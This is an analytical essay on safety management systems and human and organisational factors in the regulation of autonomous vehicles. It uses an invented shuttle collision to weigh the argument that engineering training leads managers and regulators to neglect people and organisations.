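# Organisational and human factors expertise in the safety regulation of autonomous vehicles

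## Safety management systems and human and organisational factors

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated limits, such as one mapped city or dry weather. An autonomous vehicle is one that an ADS drives, with or without a person on board to supervise it. Regulators increasingly examine the company that builds or runs the vehicle as well as the vehicle itself, and in particular the company's safety management system (SMS). An SMS is the set of formal arrangements an organisation uses to find hazards, control risk, check that the controls work and improve them.

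Some critics of this approach argue that managers and regulators who trained as engineers may neglect how people and organisations contribute to accidents. This neglect would then affect the safety management systems they write, run and audit, and through them the oversight of autonomous vehicles. Each step in this argument needs evidence, which is hard to interpret without clear definitions of a few terms that people in the field often use loosely.

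### One accident, several causes

Suppose a company runs a small autonomous shuttle between a railway station and a hospital. The company employs a safety driver to ride along, watch the ADS and take over when it fails. One wet evening the shuttle runs into a parked luggage trailer and a passenger breaks a wrist.

A technical cause of the collision was that the bracket holding the front sensor had worked loose, so the ADS located the trailer a metre to the left of its actual position. A human cause was that the safety driver did not look up when an amber light came on four seconds before the impact. The driver had watched the shuttle stop correctly for months, and the same light comes on a dozen times a shift for minor problems such as low washer fluid. There were also organisational causes. A month earlier, managers had cut the night workshop crew from four people to two, and a technician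 had emailed a supervisor about loose brackets. The supervisor had no authority to take a shuttle out of service and did not act on the email.

These explanations are all true of the same collision. An investigator who considers only the bracket or the driver will order a stronger bracket or retraining. The workshop will still have two people doing the work of four, and the next loose part will probably go unfixed as well.

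### Human factors, organisational factors and safety culture

Human factors are the ways in which people's abilities and limits, and the design of their tasks, tools and conditions, affect performance. The term also names the discipline that studies them. The amber light is a human factors problem because almost anyone would learn to ignore it. The driver's dulled attention is another. Researchers call it automation complacency, meaning that people become less watchful when they supervise automation that rarely fails.

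"Human error" is a narrower term for the act itself (the driver did not brake), without the reasons it was likely. In *Human Factors and COMAH*, a specialist inspector's account of British chemical plants, Anderson (2003) divided human failures into errors, which are physical actions that do not go as intended; mistakes, which are errors of judgement or decision; and violations, which are deliberate but usually well meant, such as short cuts. Anderson concluded that "human failures are not random events". Their frequency depends on conditions such as time pressure, workload, noise and morale, which an employer can assess and change.

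An autonomous vehicle still depends on people after its safety driver is removed. It may need remote assistance, meaning advice or confirmation from a person elsewhere who does not steer it. It also needs people to clean its sensors and tighten its brackets. Similarly, Anderson observed that more automation in chemical plants means less day-to-day involvement for operators but more maintenance, and that poor maintenance work has contributed significantly to major accidents.

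Organisational factors are features of an organisation that affect safety, such as staffing, incentives, authority, communication and priorities. Usage varies, but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator for which Anderson worked, counts them as part of human factors, along with the job and the individual. This makes sense because a staffing cut, for example, does harm by leaving people tired and hurried. A separate term is still useful because the remedies lie with different people. A designer can fix an alarm, for example, but restoring a night crew is a decision that only managers can make.

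Borderline cases show how the terms divide up the ground.

During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, more than 100 alarms sounded at once and the operators struggled to pick out the important ones (Swuste, Groeneweg and colleagues, 2017, *Safety management systems from Three Mile Island to Piper Alpha*). Such an alarm system is poorly designed for the people who use it. The problem is also organisational if operators had complained and nobody was responsible for responding. A purely technical review can miss both problems. Anderson described chemical sites that documented the electro-mechanical reliability of a safety-critical alarm in detail but did not consider whether the control room operator would respond to it.

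When management cuts staff, workload and fatigue in the workshop can increase, and a technician may skip a check as a result. An investigator could accurately call the skipped check a human error, but that would describe only the last step in the sequence.

The ignored warning is the hardest to classify, because the classification depends on why the supervisor ignored it. If the supervisor read the email and misjudged the danger, that was a mistake in Anderson's sense. If the email was one of two hundred that day, the problem was workload. If the supervisor understood the warning but could not withdraw a shuttle, the problem was how the company had distributed authority. If technicians generally knew that such emails got no answer, and most had stopped writing them, the problem was the company's safety culture.

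Safety culture means the shared beliefs and habits that affect how an organisation treats danger. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The group defined it in IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals which ensure that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". It divided safety culture into a framework that managers must provide and the response of staff at every level to that framework. Other definitions are looser. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide for the British rail industry, quotes several definitions, including "the way we do things around here", and states that no universal one exists.

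Culture differs from other organisational factors mainly in how an outsider can assess it. Rosters, bonus schemes and reporting lines are documented, but an outsider has to infer beliefs and habits from what people do. The IAEA's advisers knew that this makes self-assessment unreliable, and predicted that every organisation would respond to their description of a good safety culture with "But this is what we do already".

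Accidents tend to involve a mix of human factors, safety management systems, wider organisational issues and risk control. HSE's *Development of a working model* broke these four areas into 850 components and used them to analyse eight major accidents. It found four recurring patterns, each combining components from the different areas. One concerned competence for tasks and another the handling of conflicting priorities. Eight accidents is a small sample, and a scheme built to connect the four areas was likely to find connections. Still, the result is evidence against expecting an accident to fall within a single area.

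### What a safety management system contains

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *Safety Management Systems* (2024) describes an SMS as "a formal, top-down, organization-wide approach to managing safety risk". Reiman and Rollenhagen found no consensus in the literature on the precise content and scope of the term. Most versions in transport nonetheless share four components, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets out for airlines, airports and other aviation companies and divides into twelve elements.

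Safety policy comes first. Senior managers write down the organisation's safety objectives and who is responsible for what, ideally after consulting safety staff and trade unions. The accountable executive, who has final responsibility, signs the policy. Senior managers also appoint a safety manager, who reports to that executive on how the SMS is performing. ICAO treats the allocation of resources as the real demonstration of commitment. By that standard, the shuttle company's managers changed their safety policy when they halved the night crew, regardless of what the signed document said.

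Safety risk management involves finding hazards and deciding what to do about them. Much of the information comes from front-line staff, who report what they see. The safety manager and technical specialists then assess how likely and how severe the harm would be, and managers with budgets choose a remedy. In a hypothetical example from the FAA, pilots notice that landings at one airport have become more difficult. Under a safety management system (SMS), they tell their managers, who see several similar reports, assess the risk and notify the airport. Without an SMS, each pilot may keep the observation private. ICAO states that hazards can lie in a system's human interface or its interactions with other processes, as well as in its technical function, so the search is not limited to hardware. Which hazards are found depends a good deal on who conducts the search.

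In safety assurance, managers and internal auditors check whether the controls still work. They monitor performance, look for drift and correct it. The choice of measure matters a great deal, because injuries such as a twisted ankle have different causes from accidents such as an explosion. Anderson found that chemical sites commonly judged their safety by lost-time injuries, which keep a worker off the job, and that several sites with good figures had recently suffered major accidents.

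Assurance also includes management of change, the procedure for assessing the risk of a change before making it. Any serious autonomous vehicle company would apply this procedure to a new version of its driving software, but it might not apply it to a reduction in the night crew if the procedure was written with only equipment changes in mind. Anderson's team at the HSE listed the ten human factors topics that came up most in its inspections of major hazard sites, and organisational change and staffing levels were at the top.

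Safety promotion covers training and communication. Managers make sure staff have the skills they need for their safety duties, and the safety manager circulates lessons from incidents so that people who report a hazard learn what became of it. ICAO expects this work to encourage a good safety culture, although *Developing a Safety Management System for the Autonomous Vehicle Industry* (Wichner, Wishart and colleagues, 2024) points out that the FAA's SMS regulation never mentions safety culture.

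A second invented case from the FAA shows how the components of an SMS depend on one another. A badly calibrated tool on an aircraft assembly line causes small, repeated flight control problems. Pilots report them, the airline passes the reports to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer traces the fault to the tool, corrects the calibration process and identifies every delivered aircraft that the tool may have affected. This requires pilots trained in what to report, someone at the manufacturer with the duty to investigate, and someone else with the authority to act on aircraft already sold. Both of the FAA's cases illustrate how an SMS is meant to work, but they are not evidence that companies with an SMS behave this way.

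### Safety cases and technical standards

People easily confuse an SMS with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In its safety case, the shuttle company would argue that its shuttle is safe enough on this route with this supervision, and would support the claim with test results and analyses. The SMS is the standing organisation that produces this argument and should detect when it is no longer true. The loose bracket made part of the safety case false, and the technician's email gave the company a chance to discover this through its SMS.

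A technical standard sets written, checkable requirements for a product or for the method of developing it. American vehicle standards include requirements for brake hoses, door locks and roof strength, and a laboratory can test a brake hose without knowing anything about its manufacturer. A safety management system (SMS) contains no pass mark of that kind. A company can meet every applicable technical standard with a poor SMS, at least for a while, and can still build a vehicle that fails a test even if its SMS is excellent.

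A United Nations forum adopted global rules for automated driving in June 2026. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the rules give manufacturers separate duties to run a safety management system, validate the automated driving system through simulation and through track and road tests, document a safety case, and monitor and report on the vehicles once they are in use.

### How safety management systems spread

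*Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021) summarises how historians often divide the field into an age of technology, an age of human factors, and an age of organisations, which includes safety culture and safety management systems. Companies did not move through these ages in step, but the sequence matches the order in which major accidents forced people to pay attention to each subject.

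Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 moved away from detailed rules about particular sources of accidents. After the later accident at Three Mile Island, the President's commission blamed technical failures and human error, and also found the plant's management of safety inadequate. The managers responsible ran several sites from an office hundreds of kilometres away, and safety analysts had never considered the combination of faults that occurred. Swuste and colleagues reviewed the English and Dutch literature of the following decade and found that researchers gradually stopped treating errors as the faults of individuals and instead attributed them to poor interaction between people and a disturbed process.

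More cases followed in the 1980s. After the 1984 chemical plant disaster in Bhopal, India, the American chemical industry set up a centre that developed its own safety management framework. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge and 193 people died. Vandenborn (2018) attributes this and similar accidents of the period to human error on board combined with management failings on shore. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The public inquiry found that safety management systems were too fragmented and too inconsistently administered for such a complex installation. Companies looking for a better model borrowed heavily from quality management, through which manufacturers had learned to control the production process instead of inspecting the finished goods.

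Shipping was the first transport industry to require safety management systems (SMSs) in an international code. The judge who led the *Herald* inquiry had described a "disease of sloppiness" in the ferry company's management, and *Safety management and safety culture*, by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), quotes the phrase in its history of the code. The IMO issued guidelines in 1989, adopted the code in 1993 and made it mandatory from July 1998. The *International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (1993) requires every shipping company to have an SMS with defined lines of authority, procedures for reporting accidents, and internal audits. The company must also name a person ashore with direct access to the highest level of management. If the shuttle company had followed that last provision, the technician could have sent the email to that person instead.

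Aviation adopted safety management systems (SMS) later, and De Wolf (2026), in *Ad utrumque paratus*, calls their emergence at ICAO "late and slow". ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) first appeared in 2006, the year the FAA published its first SMS guidance. In 2010 Congress told the FAA to require an SMS of airlines, and the FAA issued the rule in 2015. The rule did not cover aircraft manufacturers. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, Congress ordered the FAA in 2020 to extend it to them, as DT Next's *US FAA to mandate use of safety tool by charter airlines, manufacturers* reports. The FAA did so in April 2024 and, on its own initiative, added charter, commuter and air tour operators. Existing manufacturers have 36 months from 28 May 2024, until May 2027, to comply.

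Transport Canada's *Background* to its aviation policy gives a safety reason for adopting SMSs. It argues that better engines and navigation had steadily reduced accidents, but that the improvement had levelled off and most of the remaining accidents had human or organisational causes, for which few technological remedies existed. It describes an SMS as the most promising alternative. On this account, the purpose of an SMS is to deal with people and organisations, so it is a problem if the people who run one are ill equipped to think about either.

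The FAA's case for extending its SMS requirement rested more on reasoning than on direct evidence. Its staff reviewed accidents from 2015 to 2019 and judged, in hindsight, that an SMS could have mitigated 35 of 215 accidents among commuter and on-demand operators and four of 33 among air tour operators. The agency relied on what it called anecdotal evidence for the experience of companies that already had an SMS. It estimated the cost of the rule at $47.4 million a year but described the benefits only qualitatively.

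Bieder (2021), in *Safety science*, examined why SMS spread so widely, using the literature and open-ended interviews with 15 people who had taken part in safety research or practice before or during the rise of SMS. The interviewees worked in universities, industry, regulators and consultancies, across several hazardous industries. Bieder found that growing academic interest in organisations had helped create the conditions for SMS, that the wider economic and political climate favoured it, and that most of the groups involved had motives beyond safety.

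One of those motives concerns regulators' workload. Wichner and colleagues, drawing on Bieder's later book *Safety Management Systems and their Origins*, describe regulators who could no longer keep up with increasingly complex technology and saw SMS as a way to share accountability with industry. Another motive is commercial. The FAA writes that an American company whose SMS matches international practice may find it easier to operate abroad.

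Fifteen recollections gathered long after the events can establish that such motives existed, but not how much each one mattered, and a regulator may want both a lighter workload and fewer accidents. If SMS spread partly because it let regulators hand work to companies, its popularity is weak evidence that it works, and safety depends a good deal on the competence of the company staff who now do that work.

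### Approving a vehicle and judging a company

Vehicle regulators work under one of two regimes. Under type approval, an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell or use it. *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, gives the example of European Union member states, where authorities test vehicles before approving them. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets the standards and the regulator acts afterwards.

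*OVSC Mission* describes how the compliance office of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks vehicles after they go on sale. The agency does not approve vehicles or issue certificates. Each year it buys a selection of new vehicles from ordinary dealers and pays independent laboratories to test them. If a vehicle appears to fail, engineers examine the data and give the manufacturer a chance to question the test. The agency may then open a formal investigation and press for a recall. If the manufacturer refuses, the case can proceed through a public hearing to a final decision of noncompliance. NHTSA (2020) added that the test procedures govern only the agency's own testing, so a manufacturer may lawfully certify a vehicle whose design makes the standard test impossible to run. This leaves the regulator with less to check on unconventional vehicles, such as those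 without a steering wheel.

The regimes differ in timing and in who bears the burden of proof, but traditionally both have the regulator assess a product. An SMS requirement means the regulator must also assess the company. Under the IMO's code for shipping, the company receives a document of compliance and each ship receives a safety management certificate. Before issuing the ship's certificate, the authority must verify that both the company and the managers on board actually follow the approved SMS. The new rules for autonomous vehicles also extend scrutiny to the company. According to the session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the UN forum that the rules rely more on the SMS, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

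An inspector can check the shuttle's brakes with a track and some instruments, but checking the shuttle company's SMS calls for different work. The inspector can begin with the documents, which will probably show a genuine reporting procedure, a named safety manager and a signed policy. But the inspector can't tell from these whether a supervisor who receives a warning can stop a vehicle, or whether technicians still bother to send warnings. Anderson's team in Britain dealt with this by interviewing people at every level, from directors to front-line operators, and comparing what they heard with what they saw on site.

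## Why engineering training may lead to neglect of people and organisations

An inspector who asks technicians whether anyone answers their emails has already decided that the reply bears on safety. Critics of engineer-led safety management think that engineering training makes people less likely to ask. Their argument has four premises:

1. Engineering training favours problems that an engineer can specify, measure and close by design.
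2. People who manage or regulate safety decide what counts as a hazard, and as evidence, by the models they were trained in.
3. Engineers hold many of the posts in which people make those decisions.
4. Human and organisational causes show up poorly in engineering models.

If all four premises are true, managers and regulators will tend to miss human and organisational causes, even when nobody is careless or acting in bad faith. The conclusion is about a pattern across many companies and agencies, so a few engineers who are excellent at spotting these causes would not refute it. The premises draw on the work of several writers, and not all of them accept the conclusion.

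### What engineers want from a solution

In *Three Cultures of Management*, a 1996 article on why companies fail to learn, Schein described three occupational cultures that misunderstand one another. Operators run the plant, fly the aircraft or serve the customers. They learn on the job that the work depends on trust and teamwork, and that they have to improvise because written rules never cover everything. Engineers, among whom Schein includes designers of any technology, even financial systems, share assumptions worldwide because they had a similar education. Their ideal solution works automatically, without people who could make mistakes. Executives answer to boards and investors for the company's finances. As they rise, they lose sight of the daily work, manage through reports and rules, and come to see employees mainly as a cost.

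Engineers and executives constantly disagree about how much safety the company can afford, but according to Schein they agree that people are a source of problems. He described engineers as preoccupied with "designing humans out of the systems rather than into them", a preference that a driverless vehicle satisfies almost completely.

Schein describes a product development team at a large car company that learned to report design problems as soon as it found them, so that a change to the chassis would not cause trouble with the tyres months later. Senior managers saw the many early reports and concluded that the team was out of control. The team finished well ahead of schedule and at lower cost, but the managers took the credit for restoring order, and the company disbanded the team. A safety manager could meet the same reaction if a new hazard reporting scheme suddenly brings in many reports.

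Schein describes an airliner that crashed a few miles short of the runway while the captain worked on a landing gear problem and the flight engineer shouted that they were running out of fuel. In simulator tests, captains heard such warnings only from a pilot of equal or higher rank. More lights and buzzers, the engineer's usual remedy, would not have helped, because crews could explain them away as faulty signals. The shuttle driver explained away the amber light in much the same way.

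Schein also argued that local reforms fade because engineers take their idea of good practice from other engineers, mostly outside the company. When an engineer who has learned to think like an operator leaves, the replacement will probably bring back the usual assumptions.

Schein's description is persuasive, but the evidence is thin for a claim about a worldwide profession. It consists of cases and conversations, including one overheard during a landing in Seattle, in which two engineers agreed that the cockpit crew was unnecessary. Schein also thought that people choose engineering because it is abstract and impersonal. If this preference comes before their training, adding a human factors course to the degree may change less than reformers hope.

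Schein accepted that engineers "recognize the human factor and design for it", but a designer can do this and still have a narrow idea of what people contribute. Schulman (2020), in *Integrating Organizational and Management Variables in the Analysis of Safety and Risk*, quotes an engineer who defended human factors engineering at a safety meeting in California in 2016 by comparing workers to electrons. Electrons will arc across the plates of an opening circuit breaker, and engineers design around the arc without calling the electrons lazy or complacent. The speaker meant this as a case against blaming operators, but Schulman objects that people appear in it only as a constraint. Operators also notice design errors and make up for them, and a designer who thinks only about constraints may leave them no means of doing so.

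Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) raise a more awkward objection in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*. They argue that their own discipline, human factors, adopted the view of people as unreliable machine parts. They trace this view to Paul Fitts, a pioneer of the field, who in 1951 compared people and machines function by function and stressed the "relative fallibility of a man to a machine". On their account, the field has since tried to make people behave more uniformly through training and procedures, or to replace them with automation. They think most systems keep running because people vary what they do. For example, anaesthetic teams using new equipment to monitor heart-bypass patients worked out their own elaborate set-up routine, without which they could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure.

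If Hollnagel and Dekker are right, engineers are not the only people with this bias, and a company cannot correct it just by hiring a human factors specialist. But the history they describe gives some support to the idea that engineering training encourages the bias. Engineers already had a powerful vocabulary for describing machines, and researchers who studied people borrowed it, so the habit of thought seems to have started in engineering.

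### What you look for is what you find

A habit of thought matters to safety only if it affects decisions. It can do so because, in the psychologist Erik Hollnagel's phrase, "what you look for is what you find". *What is Your Accident Model?*, a chapter from a guide for investigators, points out that people who investigate accidents apply an accident model whether they know it or not. An accident model is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. Some investigators picture an accident as a row of dominoes and look for the one that fell first. Others think of latent failures, weaknesses that lie hidden in an organisation until something sets them off, so they also ask about management decisions.

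An investigator using the domino model would trace the shuttle collision back to the misplaced trailer, then to the sensor, then to the loose bracket, and stop there. Good evidence would support each step. The investigator would have no reason to request the workshop's rosters, so they would not be in the file. An analyst who later reviewed a hundred such files would conclude that staffing hardly ever causes accidents, and the next investigator would have even less reason to ask about it.

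*What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) looked for this effect in eight accident investigation manuals. All eight treated accidents as one or more linear chains of cause and effect. The causes investigators found reflected the assumptions in the manual, and each cause then typically became a specific problem to fix. The researchers called this second step "what you find is what you fix".

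The aftermath of Three Mile Island shows how the two steps can work together. Early investigations traced the operators' errors to inadequate training, a control room poorly designed for people, questionable emergency procedures and poor monitoring of the plant's basic functions. The industry then improved training, bought simulators and redesigned control rooms. These changes improved human factors, but the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, called this approach a "partial response".

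The study of manuals also raises a difficulty for the premise about training, because the manuals generally did cover people, technology, organisation and information. An engineer who follows such a manual will at least consider the organisation, whatever they studied at university, so the model may come from the manual and not from the degree. A defender of the premise can fairly answer that somebody wrote the manual, and that no manual settles how far back to follow a chain of causes. But if a manual can even partly override a degree, rewriting the manual is a much quicker remedy than retraining a profession.

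### Four areas of bias

Accident investigation is only one part of a safety management system. Reiman and Rollenhagen (2011), in *Human and organizational biases affecting the management of safety*, extend the idea to the other parts, including risk analysis, safety indicators and the safety policy. They call a belief biased when it leads to actions that do not improve safety or that harm it, and sort twelve biases into four areas.

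The first reason is that people tend to explain other people's mistakes by character and their own by circumstances, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. Some workplace campaigns tell staff that they already know how to work safely and need only the right attitude. A shuttle company with this bias would retrain or dismiss the driver and leave the amber light unchanged.

People often mistakenly assume that a company works as its formal structure describes. The shuttle company's chart shows a line from technician to supervisor, so a manager may conclude that technicians' warnings reach their supervisors. The manager may also assume that the organisation changes only when managers change it, but staff adjust their routines all the time, and work can drift far from the written procedure without anyone deciding that it should.

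Beliefs about information are biased when people accept only numbers as evidence. A technician who says that the workshop "isn't right" lately may be recognising a pattern from experience, but a manager may dismiss the remark as grumbling because the technician cannot put a figure on it. Reiman and Rollenhagen also describe a yes-or-no version of this bias, in which an auditor records that a procedure exists without asking whether it works.

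The remaining area is safety models, the theories people hold about how accidents happen and what safety is. Someone who believes accidents result from simple chains of cause and effect will expect that removing the cause prevents the accident. They may also keep adding backups and barriers without considering how these interact with the rest of the system. For example, if the shuttle's dashboard had a second warning light, the driver would ignore that one too.

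Reiman and Rollenhagen drew this list of biases from the literature and their own projects in hazardous industries. They don't measure how common each bias is, and they don't single out engineers. The attribution error, for instance, occurs in people generally. The biases about structure, numbers and linear causes seem more closely related to engineering training, but that is an inference from the list. They also insist that these habits of thought work most of the time, which is why people keep them. For example, a linear explanation of a failed brake hose is usually correct. They recommend teaching managers of every background about the biases, which makes more sense than a course for engineers alone if the biases are as general as they suggest.

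### Who decides

The theorists offer little evidence that engineers hold many of the deciding posts beyond Schein's remark that some executives come out of the engineering culture. They give no figures, and other executives rise through finance or law. This claim seems the easiest of the four to test, but a proper test would need the backgrounds of the people who write safety policies, approve risk assessments and lead inspections at each agency and company.

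Engineering methods may lead to this neglect even when people without engineering training hold the posts. In *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*, a survey for the Swedish nuclear regulator, Hollnagel and Speziali (2008) found that most of the methods then used for risk assessment and accident investigation dated back to the 1960s, when engineers developed them for increasingly complex technology. Analysts created fault trees in 1961 to evaluate the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile. Methods for analysing human error multiplied only after Three Mile Island, and the concern with organisations followed Chernobyl. Hollnagel and Speziali estimated that investigation methods typically lag 20 years or more behind the systems they are meant to explain. A lawyer who runs a transport agency and approves its standard risk form may therefore be applying an engineer's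 model without having studied engineering.

The sociologist Charles Perrow disagreed more deeply with the premise. *Organizational Context of Human Factors* (Perrow, 1982), a report for the US Office of Naval Research that led to a better-known journal article in 1983, gave little weight to the idea that design engineers neglect human factors through ignorance or contempt. In Perrow's view, engineers respond to rewards set by senior managers. Companies reward designs that are compact, new and cheap to build, whereas operators want proven parts, controls they can reach and tell apart, and easy maintenance. Designers seldom learn what happened to the operators, and when operators complain, everyone else regards the complaint as self-serving.

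Perrow's main example was a high-pressure steam system that the US Navy put into about 100 ships without any input from human factors engineers. The ships had 37 serious boiler explosions in five years. Steam leaks could kill and were almost impossible to see, so sailors reportedly walked with a stick held out in front of them and watched for a leak to cut the long rag on its end. An admiral eventually agreed to recommend that the designers of the next fleet consult human factors specialists, but the navy had only eight available.

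Aircraft makers did better. Boeing had a sizeable human factors team working on the flight decks of its 757 and 767 from the start. Its designers were engineers too, so training alone cannot explain the difference. Perrow pointed to the position of the people who use the equipment. Airline pilots have high status and a union that can afford its own accident investigations, whereas a sailor in a boiler room has neither. For the shuttle company, this suggests asking how much influence the night workshop has before asking what the managers studied.

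Perrow admitted that most of this was conjecture without systematic evidence. His explanation is also compatible with a weaker version of the argument from training, because he thought that engineering schools also instil the designer's priorities. Rewards and training could easily favour the same designs. But if rewards are the main cause of the neglect, a regulator could hire psychologists and see little change, because companies would still reward the same designs.

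### What the usual methods leave out

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shuttle's sensor bracket is loose on one shift in 1,000 and that the driver misses the warning light one time in ten. If the two failures are independent, an analyst can multiply them:

0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001

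The two should coincide on one shift in 10,000. Then managers halve the night crew. Loose brackets become four times as common. Minor faults also go unrepaired for longer, so the amber light comes on more often, and the driver learns to ignore it and now misses it four times in ten:

0.004 × 0.4 = 0.0016

The risk is sixteen times higher, yet the diagram is unchanged. It has boxes for the bracket and the driver but none for the staffing cut, which raised both numbers at once, because the cut is not a component failure. Engineers know very well that a shared cause can defeat two safeguards together, and a good analyst can allow for this one if they think to consider staffing.

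Schulman argues that habit is not the only reason organisational causes are hard to fit into such models. Physical quantities have agreed definitions and scales, but terms like "leadership" and "culture" come from ordinary language. Researchers often use such terms as categories, so that an organisation is either "centralised" or "decentralised". Much of the research consists of case studies that describe failures in different terms, which makes it hard to estimate how much any one factor contributed. On this argument, social scientists are partly to blame. An engineer may reasonably ask how much a weak safety culture adds to the probability of a collision and get no usable answer.

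Engineers sometimes want evidence in another form even when what they have is adequate. Perrow heard at Boeing about a navigation radio for the 767 with knobs that were very hard to turn. When a human factors engineer pointed this out, the designers were not persuaded. The engineer then tested the knobs and showed that only the stronger half of men and the strongest quarter of women could turn them, but the designers rejected that as well. They accepted that there was a problem only after the engineer had measured the turning force of knobs on three other Boeing aircraft and formally presented the figures. By then Boeing had already ordered the equipment, and the estimated cost of the mistake was about half a million dollars. Turning force can be measured directly, but it is hard to imagine an equivalent presentation about whether technicians trust their supervisor.

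Engineers have developed methods for part of this problem, such as human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely a person is to make an error in a given task. Taylor, Carhart and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving greater resilience to major events*, note that companies already use such tools alongside engineering risk assessment. Methods for addressing organisational causes are less developed. The researchers studied twelve major events in industries from petrochemicals to space exploration and found that the events shared several organisational and cultural weaknesses. They turned the lessons into 150 statements of good practice and recommended developing these into "penetrating" questions to supplement the existing tools for engineered weaknesses, which they acknowledged would take further work. The premise that engineering models represent human and organisational causes poorly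 therefore holds up fairly well for organisations, but is weaker for individual error, which engineers have been estimating for decades.

### Four meanings of neglect

"Neglect" covers several kinds of failure, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Suppose the shuttle company's safety manager lets the cut to the night crew go ahead without a risk assessment.

The manager may not see any connection between rosters and collisions. Training could help, and so could contact with the work. Perrow suggested that designers should operate their own equipment for a while, or at least see it in use, and that experienced operators should take part in design reviews. Perrow also advised managers to temporarily assign promising design engineers to the human factors group.

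The manager may instead know that tired technicians miss things but think this unimportant compared with the performance of the sensors. A course would only repeat what the manager already knows. It might work better to present evidence from the company's own workshop, such as a count of repeat defects before and after the cut, or to change who bears the consequences.

A manager who takes the risk seriously may still think it is someone else's job, perhaps the personnel department's. Specialists can unintentionally encourage this view. In the introduction to *Human and Organisational Factors*, a 2020 collection edited by Journé, Laroche and colleagues, Claude Gilbert observes that most people in industrial safety now agree that the main remaining weaknesses are human and organisational. This agreement gives social scientists more standing, but it also allows engineers to treat the remaining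 safety problems as outside their field. The staff responsible for human and organisational factors often hold marginal positions, and senior managers listen to them mainly after an accident. The remedy is to give a named person both the duty to assess such changes and the authority to stop them.

Finally, the manager may see the risk, care about it and be responsible for it, but have no method for assessing it. The company's form requires a failure rate, and nobody knows the failure rate of a smaller night crew. More training or a clearer job description will not provide one. Researchers would have to develop better measures, and in the meantime the company could change the form to allow a reasoned written judgement.

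The argument from engineering training mainly predicts that people will fail to see a factor, and it helps to explain why methods are missing. It is less useful for explaining why a manager might understand the risk but rank it low, or assume that another department is handling it. It does not explain deliberate avoidance. Schulman points out that companies may resist studies of leadership and culture because the results could reflect badly on their managers, and that regulators may avoid such findings because a company could challenge them as subjective. A regulator in that position needs firmer legal authority, which training its engineers would not provide.

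### An engineer's model of managers and regulators

The hardest case for the argument to explain is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a method that Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced in the early 2000s. STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. A thermostat controls a room's temperature by reading it and adjusting the heating, and it fails if the reading is wrong or the heating does not respond. Leveson applied the same reasoning to a hierarchy in which legislators set limits for regulators, regulators for companies, managers for staff, and staff for the machine. At each level, someone needs the power to act on the level below, feedback about what is happening there, and a reasonably accurate picture of how it works. An accident means that control was inadequate at one or more levels, even if no component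 failed.

An analyst who used STAMP on the shuttle collision would draw the transport authority, the managers, the supervisor, the technicians, the driver and the ADS in one diagram, and check each link between them. The supervisor got accurate feedback from the technician's email but had no power to withdraw a shuttle. The managers could have restored the night crew, but they received no feedback about loose brackets. The driver's only feedback was an amber light that usually indicated nothing serious. The analyst would also ask whether the transport authority had any way of learning about the staffing cut. This method comes from control theory, a standard part of an engineering education.

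Hollnagel and Speziali placed STAMP among the few methods suited to systems that nobody can describe completely and in which disturbances spread quickly. They counted nuclear power plants as roughly of this kind, but found that simpler methods were good enough for most of the incidents that plants investigate. An engineer who uses a simple cause-and-effect method on a minor fault is therefore not necessarily neglecting anything.

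Someone who shares Hollnagel and Dekker's worries could object that STAMP still treats organisations as machines, with managers as control devices. The objection has some merit. A control diagram can show that technicians stopped sending emails, but the analyst will probably have to talk to them to learn that they stopped because they felt foolish. The diagram would still show the analyst where feedback had stopped, and so whom to talk to.

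STAMP shows that engineering can deal with organisations. Engineers may still neglect them because of what most engineers learn and which methods their employers give them. A job title is therefore a poor guide to who will notice an organisational cause. An engineer who knows STAMP would probably ask about the night crew sooner than a human factors specialist trained mainly in eyesight, reach and reaction times.

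## Evidence for the training explanation, and rival explanations

If engineering training leads people to overlook human and organisational causes, an engineer and a psychologist who examine the same accident should identify different causes. Researchers have rarely tested this directly. Most of the evidence comes from studies with other aims, and much of it fits other explanations equally well.

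### One accident seen by different professions

In November 1983, three patients died during dialysis at a hospital in Linköping, Sweden. In dialysis, a machine cleans the blood using a salt solution. Svenson (2000), in *Accident Analysis and Barrier Function (AEB) Method*, describes how a nurse accidentally switched off all the alarms. The salt concentrate ran out, nobody changed the container, and the solution weakened until it was almost pure water.

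A court found only the chief nurse guilty and gave her a conditional prison sentence, and the hospital removed her from her job. Svenson, Lekberg and Johansson, in *On perspective, expertise and differences in accident analyses* (1999), later asked engineers and psychologists who was responsible. Both groups placed the responsibility mainly elsewhere, so on this question the lawyers differed from both.

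Analysts then worked through the accident with the AEB method. They listed human errors in one column and technical errors in another, linked them in rough time order, and looked for a barrier between each error and the next that could have stopped the sequence. Svenson and colleagues found that analysts trained as engineers leaned towards listing human errors over technical ones. If the simple version of the argument from training were right, these analysts would have leaned towards technical errors.

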